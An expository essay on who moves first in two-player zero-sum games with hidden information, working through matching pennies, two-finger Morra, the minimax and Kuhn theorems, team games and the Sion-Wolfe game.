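# Order of play in zero-sum games with partial observability

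## What it means to move first when information is hidden

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Chess and poker are zero-sum. So is much worst-case planning, in which a planner imagines an opponent who makes the circumstances as bad as possible, then looks for the plan that does best against that opponent. The agent tries to maximize the number at stake, called the payoff, and the adversary tries to minimize it.

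In many of these games, the players move one after the other, and each sees only part of what has happened. Whether it matters who goes first has no single answer, largely because people use "moving first" for arrangements that have little in common. A player may act earlier, act where its opponent can see, publish its whole plan, or decide before some piece of information arrives. Merely acting earlier is harmless, but a player that acts where its opponent can see may lose everything it had at stake.

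### Strategies, information and value

An action is a single move, while a strategy is a plan for what the player does in every situation where it might have to move. A pure strategy involves no randomisation. With a mixed strategy, the player draws one pure strategy at random before play begins and then follows it, whereas with a behavioural strategy the player randomises separately at each decision.

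Game theorists draw a game as a tree with a branch for every action, and they group the positions that a player cannot tell apart into information sets. If the adversary has to move without knowing whether the agent chose heads or tails, the two positions lie in one information set. A strategy can depend only on what its player sees, so the adversary's strategy must prescribe the same action, or the same odds, at both positions.

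Most of the theory also assumes perfect recall. *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni, 2019) defines this to mean that each player "always remembers everything he knew and did earlier". With perfect recall, a behavioural strategy can reproduce the results of any mixed one, so it makes no difference which kind a player uses. Without it, the results can differ, because a player using a behavioural strategy cannot make a later coin toss agree with an earlier one it has forgotten.

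Write $u(s,t)$ for the agent's expected payoff when the agent uses strategy $s$ and the adversary uses $t$. If the agent commits first, the adversary picks the reply that minimises this payoff, so the agent can guarantee at most the maxmin value, $\max_s \min_t u(s,t)$. If the adversary commits first, the agent picks its best reply, and the adversary can hold the agent's payoff down to the minmax value, $\min_t \max_s u(s,t)$. The maxmin value never exceeds the minmax value. When they are equal, that number is the value of the game, and a pair of strategies that guarantees it to both sides is a saddle point, from which neither side gains by changing alone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they are equal in every finite game if the players may randomise.

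Games that run over many steps also need a model of the environment. The simplest is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has one player and no hidden information. At each step, the agent sees the current state, picks an action, and receives a reward. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, either over a fixed number of steps or with later rewards counting for less.

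In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent can't see the state. It receives only an observation, and several states may produce the same one, so the agent has to act on its history, the sequence of its observations and past actions. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a delivery drone. The states are the drone's locations, the actions adjust its direction and speed, and the observations are estimates of its location.

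In a partially observable stochastic game (POSG), two or more players act in a partially observable environment, each with its own observations. One player may be nature, an adversary who chooses the probabilities that govern the environment. In the models of Bovy and colleagues, the order of play specifies only whether nature sees the agent's latest action before choosing. A separate rule, stickiness, determines when nature's choice becomes fixed.

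### Four ways of being first

In the plainest sense, moving first means choosing earlier in time. Suppose the agent writes "heads" on a slip of paper at noon and seals it, and at one o'clock the adversary, who has not seen the slip, writes down its own choice. The game has the same value as if both wrote at the same moment, because each side has the same strategies and each pair of strategies leads to the same payoff. In 1952 F. B. Thompson listed swapping unseen moves as one of four changes to a game tree that leave its strategies and payoffs essentially intact. Battigalli and colleagues proved a tighter result for finite games without chance moves. Two such trees lead from the same plans to the same course of play exactly when one can be turned into the other by reordering unseen moves or making them simultaneous, and by merging or splitting one player's consecutive decisions. *Epsilon-Nash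 Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) uses the same idea to convert a sequential game under partial observation into a simultaneous one with the same value.

Battigalli and colleagues add the reservation that only the first mover can fear being spied on. This is true, but the fear applies to a different game, in which the second mover might see the first move before choosing.

In that game the agent acts first and the adversary sees the action before replying. The adversary's information set splits in two, so it can respond differently to heads and tails. Chess works the same way, since each player sees the opponent's move before replying. Observation can also be partial, as when a kicker's run-up gives a goalkeeper some information about the shot.

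A player can also go first by announcing a strategy. A tax office that publishes its intention to audit one return in twenty has committed itself to those odds without revealing which returns it will audit. Announcing a strategy differs from revealing an action, though the two are easy to confuse because both give the opponent something to respond to. Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024) separate them in *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*. They observe that most earlier work either lets the follower know the leader's odds but hides the action drawn, or lets the follower see the action perfectly, which makes announcing the odds irrelevant. In their own model, the leader announces its odds and draws an action, and the follower sees a noisy version of that action.

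The remaining arrangement concerns whether a player commits before or after receiving news about the state of the world. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, treat it as a game between a bookie, who picks a probability distribution from a given set, and an agent, who makes an observation before acting. They compare a game in which the bookie picks before the observation with one in which the bookie picks after it.

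An example from Peter Walley shows how much this can matter. Someone tosses a coin twice. Each toss is fair on its own, but the second may depend on the first in any way. It might always match the first, for instance, or always be the opposite. After seeing the first toss, the agent accepts or declines a bet on the second that pays it 2 on heads and costs it 1 on tails.

Suppose the bookie must choose the dependence before the first toss. If the second toss repeats the first with probability $c$, heads follows heads with probability $c$ and follows tails with probability $1-c$. Averaged over the first toss, the second toss is heads half the time, so an agent who always accepts expects $\tfrac12(2)+\tfrac12(-1)=\tfrac12$ whatever $c$ the bookie chooses. If the bookie instead chooses after the first toss, it makes tails certain every time, so the agent does best to decline and the payoff is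 0.

Suppose the agent is playing the game in which the bookie chose beforehand, but it recalculates the worst case after seeing the first toss. It will find that heads could now have any probability from 0 to 1, and it will decline a bet worth a half. Grünwald and Halpern call this time inconsistency. They trace it to a confusion about which game is being played, since the agent is protecting itself against a better-informed opponent than the one it has.

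### Matching pennies with a noisy signal

One small game can represent all four arrangements. The agent and the adversary each put down a coin, heads or tails. The agent wins 1 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match. Before choosing, the adversary receives a signal of the agent's coin that is correct with probability $q$. We can assume $q$ is at least one half, because the adversary could reverse a signal that was wrong more often than right.

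What can the adversary be sure of? Let it copy the signal. Whichever coin the agent has put down, the copy matches with probability $q$ and differs with probability $1-q$, so the agent's expected payoff is

$$q\,(-1) + (1-q)\,(+1) = 1-2q .$$

The figure is the same for heads and tails, so the agent cannot improve on it by randomising between them. The adversary can hold the agent to $1-2q$.

The agent can toss a fair coin. The adversary has four pure strategies: always heads, always tails, copy the signal, or play the opposite of the signal. These give the agent average payoffs of 0, 0, $1-2q$ and $2q-1$, respectively. The lowest is $1-2q$, because $q$ is at least one half, and no mixture of the strategies can give the agent a lower average. So the agent can guarantee itself at least $1-2q$. This matches the adversary's guarantee, so the value of the game is $1-2q$. The value is 0 when the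 signal is pure noise ($q=\tfrac12$), $-\tfrac12$ when the signal is right three times in four, and $-1$ when the adversary sees the coin.

The agent's toss does not have to be exactly fair. If it plays heads with probability $x$, an adversary who ignores the signal can limit the agent's expected payoff to $1-2x$ by always playing heads, or to $2x-1$ by always playing tails. Both are at least $1-2q$ as long as $x$ lies between $1-q$ and $q$. Within that range, the adversary's best guess is still whatever the signal indicates, so the bias does not lower the agent's payoff. The range contains only the fair toss when the signal is useless ($q=1/2$), and it widens to include every toss when the signal is perfect ($q=1$), because the adversary then always wins.

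The table gives the agent's payoff when both sides play as well as the arrangement lets them.

| Arrangement | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|
| Both coins hidden, in either order on the clock | $0$ |
| Agent's coin first, adversary sees the signal | $1-2q$ |
| Agent's coin first, in full view | $-1$ |
| Agent announces a fair toss, coin hidden | $0$ |
| Agent announces a fair toss, adversary also sees the signal | $1-2q$ |
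| Agent announces "heads" and must keep to it | $-1$ |
| Adversary must fix its coin before the signal arrives | $0$ |
| Adversary fixes a rule for using the signal before it arrives | $1-2q$ |
| Adversary's coin first, agent sees a signal of the same quality | $2q-1$ |

The agent loses nothing by announcing the fair toss in either row where it appears, because the adversary can't do better by knowing about it. The agent loses badly if it announces a particular coin. The adversary loses nothing by committing in advance to the rule "copy the signal", but if it has to commit to a coin, it can't use the signal. In both cases, commitment hurts a player only when it fixes a single action, leaving no room for chance or later information.

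Players in real games sometimes get a noisy signal of an opponent's move. *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2024) opens with the tennis player Andre Agassi, who worked out where Boris Becker was about to serve from the position of Becker's tongue. Kuhle's model is related to the game above but differs from it. Both players prepare a move, each gets a signal of the other's preparation, and they can scrap their plans and start again. When neither player can force the other to go ahead, the outcome depends on both signals. A player who reads the other correctly three times in four then wins 60 per cent of the time against an opponent who does so two times in three.

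Kuhle then gives one player the "initiative", the power to force play whenever its signal looks good. That player wins with probability $p$, the accuracy of its own signal. At stakes of 1 a side, its expected payoff is $2p-1$, the figure in the last row of the table. Any edge over even odds comes from the signal, not from deciding when play starts. The initiative stops the opponent from backing out of a position that looks bad. A player whose own signal is pure noise, facing an opponent whose signal is right two times in three, wins a third of the time without the initiative and half the time with it.

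How much the leader loses by being observed depends on the game. In the model of Athanasakos and Perlaza, the follower's payoff at equilibrium always lies between what it would get if it could not see the leader's action and what it would get if the leader had to play a single action in full view. In one of their examples, each player has two actions. The follower's first action gives it 8 or −6, and its second gives it −2 or 2, depending on whether the leader plays its first or second action. The follower can expect 2/9 if it sees nothing, and its payoff rises to 2 as the noise in its observation disappears.

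The other example has a saddle point in pure strategies, with a payoff of −5. The follower gains nothing from seeing the leader's move there, because the leader's best strategy is a single action that the follower could have worked out anyway. Matching pennies is the opposite case, because the agent's only protection is that the adversary cannot predict the coin.

### Why extra information cannot hurt its owner

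Having more information never made a player worse off in these cases. The same is true in every finite zero-sum game, and the proof is short.

Let $S$ be the agent's set of strategies and $T$ the adversary's, with randomised strategies included in both. Give the adversary an extra signal and change nothing else. Each of its old strategies is still available, since it can follow the old plan and disregard the signal, and it also has new strategies that make use of the signal. Its set therefore grows to some $T'$ that contains $T$. The agent sees what it saw before, so $S$ stays as it was, and every old pair of strategies gives the old payoff. For each strategy $s$ of the agent, the adversary now searches a larger set for the most damaging reply:

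$$\min_{t\in T'} u(s,t)\;\le\;\min_{t\in T} u(s,t).$$

Maximizing over $s$ on each side preserves the inequality, so the new game's value is no higher than the old one's, and the adversary does at least as well as before. If the agent receives the signal instead, the maximum is over a larger set and the minimum is over the same set, so the value cannot fall.

When the earlier mover's action is visible, the later mover gets a signal it would not have if the action were hidden, and the earlier mover gets nothing new. In a zero-sum game, being seen can therefore hurt the earlier mover but never help. The bookie who waits for the first toss also chooses with more information, and the agent's payoff drops from a half to zero.

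*Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) objects that the usual reasoning, that a player can always ignore information it does not want, comes from control problems without an opponent and does not carry over to games. In a game, the opponent may respond to the fact that a player has become better informed, and ignoring the information does not undo that response. The paper reaches the same conclusion as the proof above, but with a geometric argument.

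The objection to the slogan is fair, but I think the maxmin argument still holds. The old strategy guaranteed the old value against every strategy the opponent has, including any the opponent might switch to after learning of the new signal. The argument depends on the game being zero-sum, where a player's equilibrium payoff equals the amount the player can guarantee.

In games that are not zero-sum, more information can hurt the players. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) repeats an example in which two players guess the colour of a card, which is equally likely to be red or black. The first player guesses aloud, then the second guesses. If they agree, they get \$2 each, and if they disagree, the one who is right gets \$6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player does best to contradict the first,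 and each can expect \$3. If both see the card before guessing, both name the true colour and get \$2 each.

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argued that the usual examples of a player learning more and suffering for it compare equilibria of two different games. If both situations are part of a single larger game, a player cannot end up worse off when only their own information improves. The harm seems to come from the other players knowing about the improvement. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, interpret Neyman similarly.

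The rule also applies when one signal replaces another. The statistician David Blackwell showed in 1953 that, for a lone decision-maker, one source of information is at least as good as another in every problem exactly when adding noise to the first ("garbling" it) can reproduce the second. In matching pennies, an adversary whose signal is right nine times in ten can imitate one that is right seven times in ten by reversing the signal at random a quarter of the time, since $0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.25=0.7$. The more accurate signal is therefore at least as good, consistent with the formula $1-2q$.

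Marcin Pęski extended Blackwell's result to zero-sum games with finitely many signals, and Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extended it to a wide class of games with infinitely many. When the players' signals are independent given the state, arrangement A is at least as good for the agent as arrangement B in every game exactly when the agent in A could imitate the signal it would have in B, and the adversary in B could imitate the signal it would have in A. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) measures the difference between two arrangements as the largest change in value that switching between them can cause in any zero-sum game with payoffs below a fixed bound.

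For a particular game, though, the rule gives the direction of the effect but very little information about its size. Lehrer and Rosenberg studied repeated zero-sum games in which only one player learns about the state. They proved that the value can follow any pattern as that player's information becomes finer, provided it never decreases. The player may therefore gain nothing from the first piece of information and a great deal from the next.

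## The minimax theorem from 1928: choosing a strategy first or second

When two players choose at the same moment, neither can respond to the other. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern analysed such games by comparing them with two others that have the same options and payoffs but in which one player chooses first. In the first, which they called the minorant game, the agent chooses first and the adversary sees the choice before replying. In the second, the majorant game, the order is reversed.

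The agent never does worse in the majorant game than in the minorant game. To see why, let $s^*$ be the agent's best choice when it goes first, and $t^*$ the adversary's best choice when it goes first. Against $s^*$, no reply can push the agent below the maxmin value. Against $t^*$, no reply can lift the agent above the minmax value. Now let $s^*$ meet $t^*$. Both limits apply to the same payoff, so

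$$\max_s \min_t u(s,t)\;\le\; u(s^*,t^*)\;\le\;\min_t \max_s u(s,t).$$

When both sides choose simultaneously, the agent can still guarantee at least the maxmin value by playing $s^*$, and the adversary can still hold the agent to at most the minmax value by playing $t^*$. If the two values are equal, that number is the value of the simultaneous game. Otherwise, the difference between them is the advantage of seeing the other side's choice before choosing.

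### Two-finger Morra

Stanford CS221's *Games* lecture slides work this out for two-finger Morra, in which each player shows one or two fingers. The agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | Adversary shows one | Adversary shows two |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shows one | $2$ | $-3$ |
| Agent shows two | $-3$ | $4$ |

If the agent has to show its fingers first, the adversary shows the other number and the agent gets −3. If the adversary has to go first, the agent copies it and gets 2 for one finger or 4 for two, so the adversary shows one. The agent therefore gets 5 more by going second than by going first.

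The players now announce odds instead of fingers. The agent says it will show one finger with probability $p$, and the adversary hears this but does not see the draw. If the adversary shows one finger, the agent's expected payoff is $2p-3(1-p)=5p-3$. If the adversary shows two, it is $-3p+4(1-p)=4-7p$. The adversary will pick whichever gives the agent less. As $p$ rises, the first expression rises and the second falls, so their minimum is highest where they cross, at $p=\tfrac{7}{12}$, where both equal $-\tfrac{1}{12}$.

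If the adversary announces its odds first, the calculation is almost the same because the table is symmetric. When the adversary shows one finger with probability $q$, the agent can expect $5q-3$ from one finger or $4-7q$ from two, and will choose whichever is higher. The adversary minimizes that maximum by choosing $q=\tfrac{7}{12}$, and the agent again gets $-\tfrac{1}{12}$. The advantage of going second has therefore fallen from 5 to 0.

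This protection applies only to the best odds. An agent that announces even odds gets $-\tfrac12$, because the adversary replies with one finger every time. The player who replies doesn't need to randomise. Once the opponent's odds are fixed, a mixture's expected payoff is an average of its options' payoffs, which can't exceed the highest of them.

Economists use the term "Stackelberg strategy" for the best strategy to announce first. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025) point out in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* that in a zero-sum game this is the same as a maxmin strategy, though the two differ when the opponent has goals other than minimizing the player's payoff.

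### Why the two values meet

The French mathematician Émile Borel suspected that some games, unlike Morra, would have no value even with randomisation, according to Raghavan in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies does have one. Textbooks tend to present his theorem as a fact about linear inequalities or fixed points, but Kjeldsen, in *John von Neumann’s Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, argues that he had neither connection in mind in 1928 and recognised them only gradually. The 1944 book gives a completely different proof.

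Lynn Loomis published the proof below in 1946, and von Stengel (2022) reproduces it in half a page in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*. Let $\underline v$ be the maxmin value and $\overline v$ the minmax value, with randomisation allowed in both. Let $s^*$ now be a mixed strategy that secures $\underline v$ for the agent, and $t^*$ a mixed strategy with which the adversary holds the agent to $\overline v$. These strategies exist because each player picks from a closed and bounded set of probabilities and the payoff varies continuously with them.

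The argument uses induction on the players' total number of options. If each player has only one option, the values agree because there is nothing to choose. For a larger game, we assume that the theorem holds for every game with fewer total options.

If each of the agent's options earns exactly $\overline v$ against $t^*$, and each of the adversary's options gives the agent exactly $\underline v$ against $s^*$, then $u(s^*,t^*)$ equals both values, so $\underline v = \overline v$.

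Otherwise some option falls short, say an option $k$ of the agent's that earns strictly less than $\overline v$ against $t^*$. If the option is the adversary's, the same argument works with the roles exchanged. Removing $k$ leaves a smaller game, which has a value $w$ by assumption. The agent can also secure $w$ in the full game by never using $k$, so $w\le\underline v$.

It remains to show that $w=\overline v$. Deleting one of the agent's options cannot help it, so $w$ is not above $\overline v$. Suppose it were below. In the smaller game the adversary has a strategy $t'$ that holds every remaining option to $w$. Let the adversary play $t^*$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $t'$ with probability $\varepsilon$. Each remaining option then earns at most

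$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\overline v+\varepsilon\, w\;<\;\overline v .$$

Option $k$ earns less than $\overline v$ against $t^*$, so it also earns less than $\overline v$ against the blend if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The blend therefore holds the agent strictly below $\overline v$, which is impossible because $\overline v$ is the lowest level to which the adversary can hold the agent. So $w=\overline v$, and $\overline v=w\le\underline v\le\overline v$ gives $\underline v=\overline v$.

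The argument depends on randomisation because it requires a player to mix two options, which a player limited to single options cannot do. It also requires a finite list of options because it works down through them one at a time.

Loomis's proof establishes that good odds exist without saying how to find them. Linear programming, the study of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, does both. In Morra, the agent wants the largest guarantee $g$ that satisfies $g\le 5p-3$ and $g\le 4-7p$. To show that no choice of $p$ can beat $-\tfrac1{12}$, add $\tfrac7{12}$ of the first constraint to $\tfrac5{12}$ of the second:

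$$g\;\le\;\tfrac{7}{12}(5p-3)+\tfrac{5}{12}(4-7p)\;=\;-\tfrac1{12}.$$

The terms in $p$ cancel. The weights that make them cancel, $\tfrac7{12}$ and $\tfrac5{12}$, are the adversary's best odds.

Finding the weights that give the tightest ceiling on $g$ is itself a linear program, called the dual. It is the same problem as the adversary's search for odds that keep the agent's expected payoff as low as possible. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the two programs have equal best values if both have feasible solutions. Both do here, since any odds satisfy the constraints when paired with a suitable guarantee, and the minimax theorem follows.

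When George Dantzig described linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann replied with an impromptu lecture on duality and conjectured that duality was equivalent to his own minimax theorem. Raghavan's survey treats the two as equivalent, but von Stengel disputes this, at least for the usual proof. Dantzig's 1951 derivation of duality from the minimax theorem requires an extra assumption, and the standard tools for justifying that assumption are strong enough to prove duality directly. Von Stengel gives a repaired derivation. The dispute does not affect the proof of the minimax theorem from duality, which is the direction that matters for the order of play.

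### Kuhn's theorem and games with many moves

Morra ends after each player makes one choice. To apply the theorem to a longer game, we list every complete plan each player could follow and treat the choice of a plan as a single move. Raghavan illustrates this with a card game. The agent secretly picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3, and the adversary guesses the number until it gets it right, hearing "high" or "low" after each miss. The adversary then pays the agent the number of guesses it took.

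The agent has three plans, one for each card. The adversary has five sensible ones, such as "guess 2, then go up or down as told" or "guess 1, and if that is too low, guess 3". With pure strategies, the agent gets 1 if it must reveal its card first and 2 if the adversary must reveal its plan first. With mixed strategies, the value is $\tfrac95$. The agent guarantees this value by picking cards 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities $\tfrac25$, $\tfrac15$ and $\tfrac25$. The adversary limits the agent to $\tfrac95$ by guessing 2 first with probability $\tfrac35$, and 1 or 3 first with probability $\tfrac15$ each. If a first guess of 1 is wrong, it guesses 3 next, and vice versa.

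Any finite game reduces to a table in this way, whatever the players can see, so every finite zero-sum game has a value in mixed strategies. But the table can be enormous. A player with 20 information sets and two actions at each has $2^{20}$ plans, more than a million, while a behavioural strategy for the same player consists of 20 probabilities. People also tend to play this way, deciding as they go instead of choosing a complete plan at random before the game starts.

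Harold Kuhn's theorem of 1953 makes the substitution safe. It states that every mixed strategy of a player has a behavioural strategy with the same effect exactly when the player has perfect recall. The conversion is a matter of conditional probability. At an information set $h$, consider only the plans whose earlier choices leave $h$ within reach, and give each action $a$ its share of their total weight:

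$$\text{probability of } a \text{ at } h=\frac{\text{weight of plans that allow } h \text{ and choose } a \text{ there}}{\text{weight of plans that allow } h}.$$

Suppose the guesser in the card game gives weight $\tfrac1{10}$ to "guess 1, then 2", $\tfrac3{10}$ to "guess 1, then 3", and $\tfrac6{10}$ to starting with 2. In the behavioural version, the guesser guesses 1 first with probability $\tfrac4{10}$. If the guesser then hears that 1 was too low, they guess 2 with probability $\tfrac14$ and 3 with probability $\tfrac34$. The chance of guessing 1 and then 3 is $\tfrac4{10}\times\tfrac34=\tfrac3{10}$, as before.

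The same cancellation happens in longer games. A player with perfect recall knows at each information set which of its own choices led there. The plans that allow the next information set are therefore exactly those that allow the current one and prescribe the action leading to the next. Each numerator becomes the next denominator, so the product along any line of play equals the weight of the plans consistent with that line. A player without perfect recall may reach the same information set after different choices of its own, and then the fractions no longer cancel.

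Together, the two theorems imply that the order in which players announce their strategies does not affect the value of a finite zero-sum game with hidden information and perfect recall. Either player can publish its complete rule for randomising at every decision, and if that rule is optimal, the other player cannot gain more than the value by reading it. The order of moves within the game, and what each player learns between them, do help determine the value. In the card game, for example, the agent picks first, and the adversary hears "high" or "low" before guessing.

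### Without randomisation

If neither player may randomise in Morra, the agent gets −3 when it chooses first and 2 when it chooses second. If only the adversary may randomise, the order still matters. The agent gets −3 if it must announce a number of fingers first, but if the adversary must announce its odds first, the agent can reply with a single option and get $-\tfrac1{12}$.

The gap depends on something being hidden. In finite games where every player sees every move, pure strategies are enough. Etessami's *Games of Perfect Information* gives the standard argument, which works backwards from the end. At each final decision, the player to move takes the best action, and the resulting payoff becomes the value of that position. The same step then applies one move earlier, and so on to the start. In chess, therefore, White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw.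 Etessami dates this result to Ernst Zermelo in 1912. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's auxiliary games are also of this kind, so each has a value in pure strategies. In Morra those values are −3 and 2.

Hiding moves helps an agent much less if it cannot randomise. Li and colleagues show that, in a game without chance moves, a pure strategy guarantees the agent the same payoff whether the adversary sees every move during play or only some of them. An adversary choosing its best reply to a known strategy can work out every move in advance, so it learns nothing by watching. The result assumes only that the adversary never passes through the same information set twice. It fails when the agent randomises, as in matching pennies, where a fair toss protects the agent only while the coin stays hidden.

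In a game without chance moves, an agent with perfect recall can easily find its best pure guarantee by again working backwards, with one change. At each of its information sets, the agent takes the action with the best worst-case result over all the positions it cannot tell apart. Suppose that in Morra the adversary moves first but keeps its hand behind its back. The agent cannot tell whether the adversary chose one finger or two, and it could earn −3 whichever number it plays itself, so its guarantee is −3. The agent would get the same result if it moved first in full view, although here it moves last.

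With chance moves, deciding whether a pure strategy can guarantee a given payoff becomes NP-complete, and no fast general method is known for NP-complete problems. This is true even if the agent sees everything, as long as the adversary does not. An adversary who cannot see the outcome of a chance move has to choose one reply for several cases, so the agent's plan for one case affects the reply it meets in another, and the agent can no longer settle its decisions one at a time.

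Allowing randomisation removes both this difficulty and the gap. When both players have perfect recall, linear programming finds the best behavioural strategies in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, with or without chance moves. Li and colleagues still see reasons to study pure strategies. A regulator may require predictable behaviour in a safety-critical system, and human staff may find it hard to learn several protocols and switch between them at random. A security force that rarely changes its routine is also playing a pure strategy, as far as an attacker can tell. Going first puts such players at a disadvantage that players who can randomise do not face.

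### Without shared memory

Suppose the agent is a team of two people who cannot communicate. Each picks heads or tails, and so does the adversary. The team scores 1 if both members make the same choice and the adversary makes the other, and 0 otherwise. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) analyses an equivalent game in which the team scores when all three choices match.

Let the teammates toss independently and play heads with probabilities $x$ and $y$. If the team announces these probabilities first, the adversary can respond with tails or heads. The team scores with probability $xy$ against tails and $(1-x)(1-y)$ against heads. The product of these two numbers is $x(1-x)\cdot y(1-y)$. Neither $x(1-x)$ nor $y(1-y)$ can exceed $\tfrac14$, so the product is at most $\tfrac1{16}$ and the smaller number is at most $\tfrac14$. Two fair tosses achieve this bound, so the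 maxmin value is $\tfrac14$.

If the adversary announces its odds first, both teammates can pick the side it is less likely to play and score at least half the time. The adversary can limit them to no more than half by tossing a fair coin, because the team's chance of scoring is then half the chance that the teammates choose the same side. The minmax value is therefore $\tfrac12$, twice the maxmin value. The team does better when the adversary has to commit first, even though the game is finite and every player may randomise.

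The team cannot blend its plans. It can play "both heads" or "both tails", but a half-and-half mixture of the two requires the coins to agree, and independent tosses agree only half the time. The blending step in Loomis's proof therefore fails for the team. Farina describes how to restore it by having the teammates write joint plans before the game, seal them in envelopes, and draw one at random for both to follow. The teammates could instead use a shared signal, such as a clock, to seed the same random number generator. In the coin game, the team can then play both heads or both tails with equal probability and secure $\tfrac12$ even when it announces those odds first. The adversary must not be able to read the signal, or it would know which coin to play.

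A single player who chooses a coin, forgets the choice, and then chooses a second coin can be in the same position as the team. If the player draws a complete plan at the start and can keep to it despite forgetting, an even mixture of "heads twice" and "tails twice" secures $\tfrac12$. A player who randomises afresh at each decision can secure at most $\tfrac14$. No behavioural strategy reproduces the mixed one, which can happen because the player lacks the perfect recall that Kuhn's theorem requires. The minimax theorem still holds for this player's mixed strategies and fails only for behavioural ones.

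Li and colleagues trace this view of a forgetful player as a team to a 1957 paper by J. R. Isbell. They exclude the more extreme case of an absent-minded player, who may face the same decision twice without knowing it, because some behavioural strategies then have no mixed equivalent either.

*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) describes the best guarantee for a team whose members toss independently. In this equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but teammates may gain by changing together. In the coin game, when all three players toss fair coins, the team scores a quarter of the time. This doesn't change if one teammate switches to heads, but if both do, the team scores half the time. The game also has worse equilibria, such as everyone playing heads, where the team never scores and neither teammate can improve the result alone.

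*Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016) applies the idea to security, where one defender may control several patrols or other resources that cannot communicate, and studies how much the team loses because it cannot correlate its choices. Farina's comparison of the possible arrangements shows that a lack of communication also makes the team's best strategy harder to compute. The problem is very hard for a team that never communicates, but takes only polynomial time for one that can talk privately throughout play, because such a team is in effect one player.

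### With infinitely many strategies

Some games have no value even when both players have perfect memories and may randomise freely. Abraham Wald gave a simple example in 1945. Each player names a positive whole number, and whoever names the higher number wins 1 from the other. If the agent first announces the odds with which it will pick each number, the adversary can name a number so high that the agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of matching or beating it. The adversary can make that chance as small as it likes, so the agent can guarantee no more than −1 if it announces first. If the adversary announces first, the agent can get as close as it likes to 1.

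Wald's game has no largest number, so one might blame the unbounded choices. In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe found a game with the same defect in which both players choose numbers between 0 and 1. If the agent picks $x$ and the adversary picks $y$, the agent's payoff is

$$K(x,y)=\begin{cases}\;\;\,1 & \text{if } y<x \text{ or } y>x+\tfrac12,\\[2pt] \;\;\,0 & \text{if } y=x \text{ or } y=x+\tfrac12,\\[2pt] -1 & \text{if } x<y<x+\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

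The adversary wants to outbid the agent, but by less than $\tfrac12$. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) gives the optimal strategies. If the agent announces its odds first, it should choose 0, $\tfrac12$ and 1 with probability $\tfrac13$ each, which guarantees it $\tfrac13$. For instance, if the adversary replies with 1, the agent wins with 0 and ties with the other two. If the adversary announces first, it should choose $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac12$ and 1 with probabilities $\tfrac17$, $\tfrac27$ and $\tfrac47$. The agent can then get at most $\tfrac37$, by choosing 0, 1 or any number strictly between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac12$. Each side therefore does better when it hears the other's odds before choosing.

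Aspect and Ewerhart explain the gap as a contest to bid as close as possible to $\tfrac12$ while staying below it. There is no largest number below $\tfrac12$, so whoever replies can always bid between the other player's bid and $\tfrac12$. They test this by restricting one player to an evenly spaced grid that includes $\tfrac12$. The game has value $\tfrac13$ if only the agent is restricted and $\tfrac37$ if only the adversary is, so the advantage goes to the player who can still bid between grid points.

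Restricting both players to a grid makes the game finite, so by von Neumann's theorem it has a single value. That value depends on the grid, so it doesn't settle what the infinite game is worth. With an even number of steps, the value is $\tfrac25$ however fine the grid becomes. With an odd number, the grid misses $\tfrac12$ and the value is $\tfrac37$. If the payoffs on the odd grid are adjusted slightly to restore the ties at a distance of about one half, the value can be $\tfrac13$, $\tfrac25$ or $\tfrac12$, depending on the adjustment, and $\tfrac12$ lies outside the range between the infinite game's two values. Replacing a continuous problem with a fine grid can therefore hide the fact that going second matters in the original problem.

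Jean Ville proved in 1938 that games on the unit square have a value, even though each player has infinitely many choices, if the payoff varies continuously with both choices. In Sion and Wolfe's game, which has no value, the payoff jumps from 1 to −1 as the adversary's number passes the agent's. Nature in a robust POMDP also chooses from a continuum of probabilities, so the existence of a saddle point there must be proved separately.

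Even with jumps in the payoff, the two values differ only when the margin in the payoff rule is exactly $\tfrac12$. When Aspect and Ewerhart replace that margin with any number between $\tfrac12$ and 1, both values equal $\tfrac13$, and with any number between $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac12$, both equal $\tfrac12$. The example still has wider interest because it is equivalent to a version of Colonel Blotto, a standard model of dividing forces between battlefields, with two battlefields and a head start for one side.

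## Private information from 1950: when an early move reveals what a player knows

In matching pennies, the adversary wants to see the agent's coin because the coin itself decides who wins. An opponent may also watch a move to infer what the player probably knows, since a player with private information, such as a hand of cards, usually acts on it.

A small game isolates this effect. Chance picks state A or state B with equal probability, and only the agent learns which. The agent picks a letter, and the adversary guesses the state. The agent earns 1 if its letter matches the state and loses 2 if the adversary guesses correctly. The adversary's guess doesn't affect what the agent earns from its letter, so the letter is useful to the adversary only as a clue to the state.

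If the adversary can't see the letter, the agent matches the state every time and earns 1. The adversary has to guess and is right half the time, which lowers the agent's payoff by 1 on average, so the value is 0.

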